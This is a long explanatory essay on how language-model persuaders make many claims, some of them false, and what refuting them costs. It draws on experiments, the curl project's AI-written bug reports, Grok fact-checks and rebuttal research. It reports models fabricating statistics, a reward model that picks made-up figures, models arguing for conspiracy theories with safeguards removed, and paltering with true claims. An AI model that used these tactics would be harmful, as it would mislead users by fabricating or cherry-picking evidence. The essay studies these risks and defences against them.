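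| Model | Accurate claims with other prompts | Accurate claims with the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The prompt asked for high-quality facts, so it did not encourage carelessness. One plausible explanation for the errors is that a model runs out of facts that were common in its training text and then makes up likely-sounding percentages in place of real ones it has not learned. If so, the twentieth statistic about bus fares would be wrong more often than the third. Comparing early and late claims from the same conversations would test this.

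The loss of accuracy also depended on the model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost significantly less accuracy under the information prompt than the two models in the table. With the other prompts, GPT-4.5 was 12 points more accurate in the third experiment than in the second, for unclear reasons, so the randomised comparison between prompts within one experiment is safer than a comparison across experiments.

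### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The second model in the 2025 experiments, called a reward model, picked the most promising of 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment). Hackenburg and colleagues made it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations. The persuading model stayed the same.

Suppose someone objects that free buses for teenagers would run empty (the replies and scores here are hypothetical). One candidate reply is that most routes already run with spare seats, and the reward model predicts a shift of 3.1 points. Another is that ridership rose by 41% in a named town, a figure the persuading model made up, and the predicted shift is 3.8. A third is a question about which routes the person uses, with a predicted shift of 2.0. The program sends the reply with the made-up figure because the score depends only on predicted persuasion.

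Choosing replies only for persuasiveness would not lower accuracy if the persuasive replies were as accurate as the others. Among the open models, however, the reward model raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The replies that scored well were therefore slightly more likely to contain errors, perhaps because they made more claims or more specific ones.

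The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to write like a set of examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but added only 0.26 points of persuasion, which could easily be chance. It is unclear why accuracy rose. Many of the examples may have come from GPT-4o, which was more accurate, and the open models may have learned to write more accurately from them.

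Developers' own post-training had much larger effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Outside researchers think the two versions are about the same size, so post-training probably caused both changes. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had done differently.

### How many false claims a listener hears

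To estimate what a chatbot designed for maximum persuasion would do, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and information about the user was predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% (about 6.6) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about 0.9) were inaccurate.

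The number of claims rose fourfold and the number of inaccurate ones about sevenfold. At the average error rate of 16%, 22.1 claims would have included about 3.5 inaccurate ones. So slightly less than half of the increase in inaccurate claims came from making more claims, and the rest came from a higher error rate. The 500 conversations probably came mainly from a few models using the information prompt, so part of the higher error rate may be due to those particular models.

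Accurate claims also rose, from about 4.7 to 15.5 per conversation. Someone who believed every claim would have picked up more than twice as many accurate claims as inaccurate ones. This may help explain why, in the trials by Luettgau and colleagues, people's political knowledge improved even when GPT-4o was trying to persuade them. The inaccurate claims include everything that scored 50 or below, so some of the 6.6 may be exaggerations or half-truths.

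### Whether false claims persuade better

Models could become less accurate as they become more persuasive because false claims are more persuasive, or because errors accumulate when a model makes many claims. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert points out that the research does not claim that inaccurate information is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the two explanations in two ways, and both results suggest that the errors are a by-product of making many claims.

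In one test, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, was explicitly told to use fabricated information. It shifted opinions by 0.73 points less than it did with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence about the effect of fabrication than it seems, because the model barely followed the instruction. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. A model that invented most of its evidence might have had a different effect.

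The other test compared all the conditions in each experiment, using the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones to predict how far opinions moved. If the total stays fixed, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one. For example, if two conditions both average 20 claims, but one averages three false claims and the other six, the second should move opinions further if false claims persuade more than true ones. With the total held fixed, the number of inaccurate claims had no significant positive effect in any of the three experiments. So false claims were not detectably more persuasive than true ones, though they may have been equally persuasive.

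In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across the 13 groups of conversations, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. This suggests that listeners were not discounting the false claims, because if they had been, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

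Listeners also seemed unable to tell when they were hearing falsehoods. After each conversation they rated how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up", and the correlation between this rating and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05. The share of inaccurate claims therefore accounted for only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in suspicion. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. The ratings of how much people felt they had learned, which fell when the researchers slowed the models down, therefore cannot show whether what they learned was true.

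These results support the overwhelming view's claim that a false statement helps the speaker as much as a true one when nobody has time to check. They also imply that a persuader with plenty of true claims gains little by lying. If the chatbot with 22.1 claims dropped its 6.6 inaccurate ones, it would lose about 1.3 of its 15.9 points, assuming a loss of 2.6 points of persuasion per halving of claims, the generous estimate from the comparison of fast and slow models. It should lose nothing if it replaced them with true claims.

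### Candidates of the left and right

The number of true claims available to a model may depend on which side it argues for. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for one of two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

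In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that *Nature* published with the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that this happened even though the models were explicitly instructed to remain truthful. They suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". Models learn from text that people have written, so if the text supporting one side contains more errors, the models' arguments for that side will probably contain more too. The program that checked the claims may also have been biased to the left. The bias would have to be fairly consistent to produce the same result in three countries, but the program's close average agreement with human fact-checkers would not rule it out.

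Lin and colleagues also tested what happened when models had to argue without facts and evidence. In Canada, conversations with a model supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When the model had to avoid facts, the rise was 2.5 points. Lin and colleagues found no reliable difference between arguing with and without facts for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either Polish candidate.

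Voting intentions change only when someone switches candidate, so they may hide smaller changes of opinion. Still, the evidence that facts matter is more uneven for votes than for conspiracy beliefs, where Costello and colleagues found that banning facts and reasoning removed most of the effect. Using facts clearly won votes for only one candidate, and the models were less accurate for that candidate's side. This fits the finding that people respond to claims whether or not they are true.

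### Promoting conspiracy theories

A false conspiracy theory has fewer true facts in its favor than a political candidate does. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A computer then assigned each participant to a model that argued for or against the theory. A web-searching model rated 91% of the theories false.

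Three of the four experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Claims count as false here if they scored below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | False claims | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims |
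|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the models promoted theories about as well as they debunked them, although they made far more false claims when promoting. Participants in the first experiment rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the debunking model) and said it gave them more new information.

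Instructing the model to be accurate cut its promoting effect by about two-thirds and left its debunking effect almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of promoting conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it while setting out accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's. The instruction may also have made the model's tone more cautious, so accuracy alone may not explain the remaining loss.

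Making the model accurate did not greatly reduce the number of claims it made. The conversations in the three experiments averaged 12.9, 12.6 and 12.0 substantive, checkable claims about the theory. But these averages combine conversations that promoted the theory with conversations that debunked it, so they don't show whether the accurate model made as many points in the theory's favour.

A model can also mislead with true claims. In the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, as the creationist did with Gould's remark about the fossil record. Requiring each claim to be true therefore limits a promoter of conspiracy theories but does not prevent them from raising belief.

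The fourth experiment compared four newer models, with a prompt that allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as told | False claims when told to promote | Change in belief when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

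GPT-5.2 had a low rate of false claims largely because it mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote. Among the three models that followed the instruction, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief most. With only three models this may mean little, but it doesn't support the idea that more false claims produce more persuasion.

True conclusions did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Debunking also changed what people said they would post on social media much more than promotion. When a second conversation corrected the promoting model's false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level.

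*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports a truth advantage. In conversations, true claims persuaded people more than false ones did, but a bare hint moved people from true to false answers as easily as from false to true. The paper calls the advantage fragile because models may argue better for positions they already favour. If so, a developer could remove the advantage by training a model to favour falsehoods.

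### What accuracy costs a persuader

Among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues gave identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Ten times more computation in the initial training went with 1.83 more points of persuasion. This suggests that making many persuasive claims doesn't require falsehood.

Commercial models, which developers post-train in different ways, did not follow this pattern. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a far smaller open model. The rate for GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, was about 13 points lower. In the 2026 experiments, all the models had the same information prompt, yet some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. These differences suggest that the loss of accuracy depends heavily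 on how developers train the models.

The reward model could probably have picked more accurate replies with little loss of persuasiveness. Suppose a program checked all 12 candidate replies and rejected four as inaccurate, leaving the reward model to choose from eight. If accuracy and persuasiveness were unrelated among the candidates, and persuasiveness followed a bell curve, the best of eight would keep about 87% of the gain from choosing the best of 12. The open models' gain of 2.32 points would shrink by about 0.3 points. The loss would be somewhat larger in practice, because the persuasive candidates were slightly less accurate. The check would also have to be fast enough not to keep users waiting too long.

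More accurate models would still make many false claims if they kept making so many claims. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the coached debaters' claims were false, at about 4.5 claims per conversation each listener would hear 0.9 false claims on average. A model making 37 claims would need to be almost 98% accurate to match that.

Being accurate makes a persuader less persuasive when its conclusion is false, and training cannot easily fix this because true evidence for the conclusion is scarce. On most of the political issues in the British experiments, a model could in principle replace a false claim with a true one and be just as persuasive. But the model promoting conspiracy theories lost about a third of its effect when instructed to be accurate, even in the conversations where it followed that instruction.

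## What it costs to refute a claim and what it costs to make one

Listeners in the British experiments could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and nobody was there to correct the errors. Someone would have had to look up each claim and tell the listeners which were wrong. According to Brandolini's saying, this takes about ten times as much effort as making the claims, but in practice the ratio varies enormously.

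Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada, told the *Montreal Gazette* in 2021 that he had spent three days on the claims in a COVID-19 video that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes. That is 96 times as long, assuming eight-hour working days. Yates had to call experts, transcribe the interviews and write an article that people would want to read.

Refuting a claim can also take less effort than making it. A mathematician may work for a year on a general claim that a colleague refutes in a minute with one counterexample. A statistic with a link to its source may take no longer to check than it took to write. Brandolini's saying fits best when the speaker doesn't care whether the claim is true, because a careful speaker has already done much of the checking.

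### Finding, checking, explaining and reaching

Suppose a leaflet states that teenagers' bus trips rose by 30% after a city made them free, and that this is false. To refute it, someone has to do four things:

- find the claim, which means noticing the leaflet and working out exactly what it asserts;
- check it, by getting hold of the trip figures;
- explain the error, for example that the leaflet compared a summer month with a winter one;
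- reach the people who read the leaflet.

The parts of this work grow in different ways as the number of claims rises. A checker doesn't know in advance which claims are false, so they have to find and check all of them but explain only the false ones. A single reply can carry ten corrections to the same readers, so the effort of reaching them depends mostly on how many readers there are and how hard they are to find again.

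The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 experiments contained about 22 claims, between six and seven of them inaccurate. If checking a claim took 10 minutes and explaining an error took 20 (both figures are invented), a fact-checker would need 220 minutes for the checking and about 130 for the explanations. That is nearly six hours of work on a conversation that might have lasted nine minutes, and the fact-checker would still have to contact the person who had it.

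### How many claims go unanswered

In a debate, a simple formula gives the share of claims that an opponent has no time to answer. Let n be the number of claims, r the time it takes to refute one, and B the opponent's total time. The opponent can answer B / r claims, so if B is less than n × r,

share left unanswered = 1 − B / (n × r)

If B is larger than that, the opponent can answer everything and the share is zero.

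Suppose each side has ten minutes, a claim takes 30 seconds to make, and a rebuttal takes five minutes. The speaker makes 20 claims and the opponent answers two, which leaves 18, or 90%, unanswered. The share was the same for the 45-minute turns considered earlier, because when both sides have equal time it depends only on the ratio of rebuttal time to claim time. To answer half of the 20 claims, the opponent would need 50 minutes or would have to refute each claim in one minute.

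The formula assumes that every claim needs its own answer and that the opponent is unprepared. A biologist who had studied Gish's earlier debates could have done the finding and checking beforehand, so that r would include only the time to speak. And if ten of the claims rest on the same mistake, one rebuttal answers all ten. Experienced opponents should therefore do much better than the formula predicts. The formula also treats all claims as equally important, although an audience may care about only two or three.

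### What professionals spend on one claim

Published estimates of how long professional fact-checking takes are rough. Naeemul Hassan and colleagues, who were developing software to help fact-checkers, wrote in 2015 that a typical article about one factual claim takes about a day to research and write. An eight-hour working day is 960 times as long as a 30-second claim. This ratio overstates the fact-checker's disadvantage, because a published article can serve everyone who meets the same claim later.

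At a day per claim, checking the 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments would have taken one person about 2,000 years. Language models checked them instead, but they had also produced the claims, and people disagree about whether the technology helps those who make claims more than those who check them. Some expect it to make claims almost effortless to produce, overwhelming anyone who has to check them, and their best example is an open-source software project. Others expect checking to become almost effortless too, which would shrink or remove the old difference in effort, and their best example is the social network X.

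### Machine-written reports to the curl project

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates that there are about thirty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws, through a website called HackerOne. Each report is a claim that some part of the code is dangerous, and the security team has to find out whether it is.

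Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl's security team occupied three or four of its seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl. About a fifth of the year's reports were "AI slop", worthless text that a language model had evidently written, and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. On these figures, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours checking reports for every genuine vulnerability.

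Nobody recorded how long the reports took to write. If a typical bad one took ten minutes with a chatbot, the team spent between 9 and 72 times as long refuting it, so Brandolini's factor of ten is near the bottom of the range. These figures include little more than the time spent checking, because the claims arrived in the team's own inbox and the team had only itself to convince.

The curl project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to make things up. By then the project had paid over $100,000 for reports of 87 real vulnerabilities, but the share of reports that the team confirmed had fallen from above 15% to below 5%. Some people suggested charging a fee to submit a report, which would have moved part of the cost back to the person making the claim. Stenberg rejected this because international payments are complicated to collect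 and a fee would also deter people with genuine findings. curl was not typical. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to comparable projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or declined.

Fewer reports came in after the payments ended, which suggested that the incentive had been the problem. The number then rose again without payments, and this time the reports were good. According to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16% by April, although nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. When someone asked on social media what the project had done to improve the quality, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

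Before mid-2026 the curl team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July so that the maintainers could rest. By autumn he thought the invented reports were practically gone, but that the new problem, "high volume, high quality" reports, was much harder.

Since the bounty closed, the project's checkers have become busier even though the claims have become more accurate, because a true report also takes time to confirm and then requires a repair. This experience therefore doesn't show false claims overwhelming the checkers. Machines have also changed how much work checking takes. Reports now usually include a small program that triggers the flaw, which a reporter can produce with "a prompt or two" and which saves the team a lot of work. But the reports run to hundreds of lines and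 are repetitive, so they take longer to read.

One batch from November 2026 shows how much judgement is still needed. The AI company Anthropic, whose scanning service the project had joined, sent one email listing 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers took several days to classify them all, and Stenberg published the results.

| The maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | 5 |
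| Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only five were what the email called them. The wrong one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. A checker who accepts everything on such a list because most of it is right may do damage. The team can't ignore the reports either, because the same scanner had found one of the most serious vulnerabilities in curl in years.

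### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, anyone can request a fact-check by typing only a few words. They reply to a post, tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, and ask "is this true?", and Grok posts a public answer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

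In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and found that its median reply came after 59 seconds. They compared this with Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections and X displays those that enough other volunteers rate as helpful. Only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about ever displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. A reply within a minute is nearly 500 times faster than a professional fact-check that takes a working day.

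The accuracy of these answers is harder to judge. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren report that in a newer version of the study, which used 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. Grok thus agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did. But the fact-checkers disagreed with one another on about four posts in ten, so many of the posts must have been hard to rate, and on such posts agreement is a poor measure of who is right.

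Other tests are less favourable. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, although the test used only ten claims, all false and already spreading online. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims rated by the American website PolitiFact. The models did better when researchers gave them selected evidence.

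That evidence sometimes comes from professional fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of posts about the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, found that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated images, but in other cases gave accurate answers and cited fact-checkers, including Factnameh. In those cases, the user gets an answer with very little effort because a person has already investigated the claim. A machine may have much less evidence to draw on when a false claim is new and no one has investigated it.

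Most of Grok's answers are also hard to verify. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no support. A user who gets an unsupported verdict on a post has to check the verdict as well as the post.

Even a fairly good checker makes many mistakes on a long list. Suppose a model makes 20 claims, six of them false, and an automatic checker judges each claim correctly 80% of the time. On average it will catch 4.8 of the false claims and miss 1.2, but it will also reject 2.8 of the 14 true ones, so more than a third of the claims it rejects will be true. These wrong rejections matter because people ask about true claims as often as false ones. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true.

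The difference between X and curl is partly in how reliable an answer people need. Someone scrolling through X may be content with a probable answer in a minute. The curl team can't accept verdicts that are right 80% of the time when a mistake could affect billions of devices, so its members still read the code themselves. Machines have made rough checks very quick, but a check that someone can safely rely on still takes hours.

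### Getting a correction to the same people

Machines have not made it easier to reach the people who heard the claim. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Fewer than a fifth of these exchanges were requests to verify something, so the figure may differ for fact-checks. But replies probably got few views because about 80% of requests were made inside existing threads, where casual readers seldom look, and that reason applies to fact-checks too.

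The answers also come late. Users who wanted to verify a post asked Grok a median of six hours after it appeared, so even a reply within minutes missed people who had already read the post and moved on. The first helpful Community Note took a median of 21 hours. Jonathan Swift complained in 1710 that "Falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it". Faster checking has mostly shortened the wait after someone asks.

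Platforms control much of the effort needed to refute a claim. Volunteers checked posts that people had questioned and wrote 2,981 Community Notes confirming that the posts were accurate. X displayed none of these notes because its rules allow it to show only notes that call a post misleading.

A correction can work well when it reaches someone, as the follow-up conversations about conspiracy theories did. But those participants had signed up for a study and were still at their screens, unlike most readers of a false post.

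False claims are harder to refute when a chatbot makes them in private conversations. A newspaper can answer a televised speech once for everyone who watched it. A chatbot may give each user a different set of claims that no opponent or journalist sees, so outsiders can't correct them, and one correction wouldn't cover what every user was told. Users could ask a second chatbot to check the first, but those who can't tell that a claim is false have little reason to.

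### A listener who can check one fact

A listener without outside help may have time to check only one thing. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein worked out how such a listener should decide. In their model, a speaker wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts, which only the speaker knows. The speaker can say anything about either fact, and the listener can verify only one.

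The listener chooses a rule in advance for which fact to check after hearing the speaker, and which results are good enough to accept the request. The speaker knows the rule and says whatever gives the best chance of success. The best rule leads the listener to make the fewest mistakes, counting both accepting bad requests and refusing good ones.

Suppose a campaigner wants a councillor to support free bus travel. The scheme has a score between 0 and 1 for its effect on school attendance and another for affordability. All combinations are equally likely, and the scheme deserves support if the two scores add up to at least 1. The councillor could use any of these rules:

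| The councillor's rule | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Decide without checking | 50% |
| Always check attendance, and accept a score of at least 1/2 | 25% |
| Ask for both scores, check one at random, and accept if it is as stated and the stated total is at least 1 | 25% |
| Let the campaigner choose which score to check, and accept if it is at least 2/3 | About 17% |

The third rule is less strict than it looks, because a campaigner with a bad scheme can report one score truthfully, exaggerate the other, and get away with it half the time. The last rule does better because a campaigner with a good scheme can direct the councillor to the scheme's best feature. It is the best possible rule in this example.

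The threshold has to be higher than 1/2 because the campaigner will choose the better score, m. The other score is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and m, and the scheme deserves support only if that other score is at least 1 − m. The chance of this is (2m − 1) / m, which is 33% when m is 0.6, 50% when m is 2/3, and 75% when m is 0.8. The scheme is therefore more likely than not to deserve support when m is above 2/3.

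No rule can avoid every mistake. Suppose three schemes score 0.7 and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, and 0.1 and 0.7 on attendance and affordability, and only the first deserves support. If the councillor accepts the first scheme after checking attendance, the second campaigner can make the same speech and pass the same check. If she accepts it after checking affordability, the third campaigner can do so. Choosing the check at random only divides the risk between them. The chances of a mistake over the three schemes therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein showed that constraints of this kind are enough to calculate the best rule.

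Under such a rule, a speaker gains nothing by making forty claims, because the listener's decision depends only on the fact she checks. But the rule works less well when the speaker has more facts to choose from. With 20 independent scores instead of two, the highest would average about 0.95 even for a mediocre scheme, so a score of 2/3 would be almost no evidence that the scheme is good. The councillor would have to demand a much higher score or choose for herself what to check.

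The listener in the model also has advantages that real audiences lack. The councillor knows which facts matter, how they combine and how likely each score is, and her one check is always correct. Someone at one of Gish's debates had no list of the relevant facts and could not look anything up during the evening. Someone with a phone could now ask a chatbot about one claim, but the answer might be wrong, so a cautious listener should require even stronger evidence than the rule suggests.

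## How to answer a speaker who makes too many claims to check

An opponent who faces twenty claims and has time for two rebuttals can answer the speaker's strongest claim, answer the worst one, or address the speaker's method. Researchers have tested addressing the method in experiments. Whether to answer the strongest or the worst claim depends mainly on how listeners combine what they hear, which the averaging rule and Bayes' rule can help to work out.

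### The strongest claim or the worst

The listener in the averaging example starts at 2 on a ten-point scale, hears two points of strength 8 and two of strength 4, and ends at 5.2. If the opponent refutes a strong point so thoroughly that the listener ignores it, the average falls to 4.5. Refuting a weak point that thoroughly raises the average to 5.5, which helps the speaker. If the listener instead remembers the refuted point and counts it as 0, refuting a strong one lowers the average to 3.6 and refuting a weak one lowers it to 4.4. The strongest claim is the better target in both cases. Bayes' rule also favours refuting the strongest claim, because it changes the odds most.

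A single false claim in a long list is weak evidence that the speaker is careless. Refuting the worst claim takes little time and may still make the audience think the speaker is careless. Suppose careful speakers get 4% of their claims wrong and careless ones 30%. In a list of 20 claims, a careful speaker has a 56% chance of making at least one mistake, and a careless speaker almost certainly makes one. If an opponent searches the whole list for a false claim and finds one, a listener who thought the speaker equally likely to be careful or careless should now think carelessness only about 64% likely.

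Attacking the strongest claim is also risky, because the claim may be true. If it is, the opponent has to concede it and argue about what follows from it, which takes longer than a refutation. Either choice also leaves 18 claims unanswered, and Scott's "Yeah, but..." syndrome applies to all of them.

### Naming the method

A technique rebuttal points out the misleading methods a speaker uses instead of answering the claims one by one. Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, compared it with a topic rebuttal, which gives the facts about the subject. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Participants heard or read a radio discussion in which a guest argued against vaccination for an invented disease or, in one experiment, against action on climate change.

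In the vaccination version, the guest insisted that a vaccine must be 100% safe. The topic rebuttal described the vaccine's safety checks. The technique rebuttal was that he was asking for the impossible, because no medical product is entirely without risk. A computer assigned each participant to hear one rebuttal, both, or neither. Participants rated their attitudes and intentions before and after.

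| Comparison | Benefit for attitudes | Benefit for intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply, against no reply | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Facts, against no facts | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Naming the technique, against not naming it | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both kinds of reply, against one | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The figures are in standard deviations. The second and third rows are smaller than the first because half of each comparison group heard the other kind of reply. The effect in the last row could be due to chance, since the intervals include zero (−0.04 to 0.32 for attitudes and −0.02 to 0.20 for intentions). In the largest experiment, with 921 people, facts helped when the advocate had not named the technique, but had no detectable further effect when he had. Theories of persuasion predicted that the combined reply would do better because it was longer and contained more arguments. So the number of arguments in a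 reply apparently matters little, at least over this small range.

These results only indirectly support technique rebuttal as an answer to a gallop. The guest made two arguments, and the advocate had time to answer both. Schmid and Betsch's five techniques (fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, false logic and selective evidence) don't include making too many claims, so their experiments don't show what happens when someone tells an audience that a speaker is galloping.

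Technique rebuttal is attractive against a gallop because it takes little work. Schmid and Betsch sort the common arguments against vaccination into five topics and five techniques, which makes 25 combinations, but an advocate who rebuts only by topic or only by technique needs just five prepared messages. The techniques also recur in other subjects, so the five technique messages would serve in a debate about climate too. If a galloper's 20 claims all rely on selective evidence, one explanation with one example can cover them all, provided the audience believes that the other 19 are like the example.

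That proviso is also the weakness of a technique rebuttal. Gish objected to Miller's list as a method, even though Miller's claims were true. An opponent who has no answer to an accurate list can always call it a gallop. A technique rebuttal should therefore show that at least one of the speaker's claims is misleading.

The way a reply ends may also matter. In one experiment, the advocate who only named his opponent's techniques finished by calling the opponent's claims untenable. Participants rated his character more negatively than the other advocates', and naming the techniques had no detectable effect. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the wording was responsible, and afterwards had every advocate end by recommending the vaccine. The harsh tone may not have been the cause, because *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports that hostility makes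 little difference to how persuasive rebuttals are on social media.

Explaining an opponent's misleading technique may work better than correcting the facts when the opponent speaks second. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* describes a study in which explaining the technique worked equally well before and after people met the misinformation, while factual corrections did nothing if the misinformation came afterwards. A warning that is too general is less effective, however. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, a warning about people's tendency to keep believing retracted claims helped, but specific counter-arguments helped more. The researchers recommend the warning when no good counter-argument is available or time is short.

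### Whether to turn up at all

Schmid and Betsch's experiments partly contradict Scott's advice not to debate, because people who heard no reply moved furthest towards the guest's view. But even when an advocate replied, the discussion usually left people less favourable to vaccination than before. The best outcome was probably no discussion, and Schmid and Betsch say the advocate should refuse to take part if that would cancel the event. So Scott's advice is right unless the organisers will let the galloper speak anyway.

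Rebuttal did the most for the people most at risk. Among the more conservative half of the American participants, either kind of rebuttal made a difference of about 14 or 15 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 5 to 7 points among the more liberal half. This analysis was exploratory, and the pattern did not appear in Germany. The researchers could not tell how long the benefit lasted. They contacted one group again after a week but did not analyse the answers, because the people whom the combined reply had protected best tended to drop out.

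### Checking a few claims at random

A listener cannot check 22 claims but can perhaps check three. If a share f of a speaker's claims is false and the listener checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^k

In the 2025 British experiments, 29.7% of claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. A speaker with a 4% error rate is included for comparison.

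| Share of claims that are false | 1 check | 3 checks | 5 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.7% | 30% | 65% | 83% | 97% |
| 16% | 16% | 41% | 58% | 83% |
| 4% | 4% | 12% | 18% | 34% |

Three checks would expose the most persuasive kind of conversation about two times in three, and the average one less than half the time.

One of the calculation's three assumptions is that each claim has the same chance of being false, whether or not the others are. If half of all conversations contained no false claims and 59.4% of the claims in each of the others were false, the average would still be 29.7%, but checking three claims would find at least one false one in only 47% of conversations. Drawing the three claims from a list of 22 instead of an endless supply makes much less difference.

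The listener must also choose at random which claims to check. If the speaker chooses them, they will all be sound. If the listener picks the claims that look suspicious, she will find more errors but can infer less from them about the rest. A speaker can still make errors harder to catch by padding the list with obvious truths. Adding 20 of them to 20 claims, six of which are false, cuts the chance that three random checks catch a false claim from 66% to 39%. It is therefore better to choose at random from only the claims that the conclusion depends on.

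The third assumption is that the checker is reliable. If the listener uses a chatbot that judges each claim correctly 80% of the time, a speaker whose claims are all true would still get at least one verdict of "false" in three checks 49% of the time. A single "false" verdict is therefore very weak evidence against the speaker until the listener has confirmed it.

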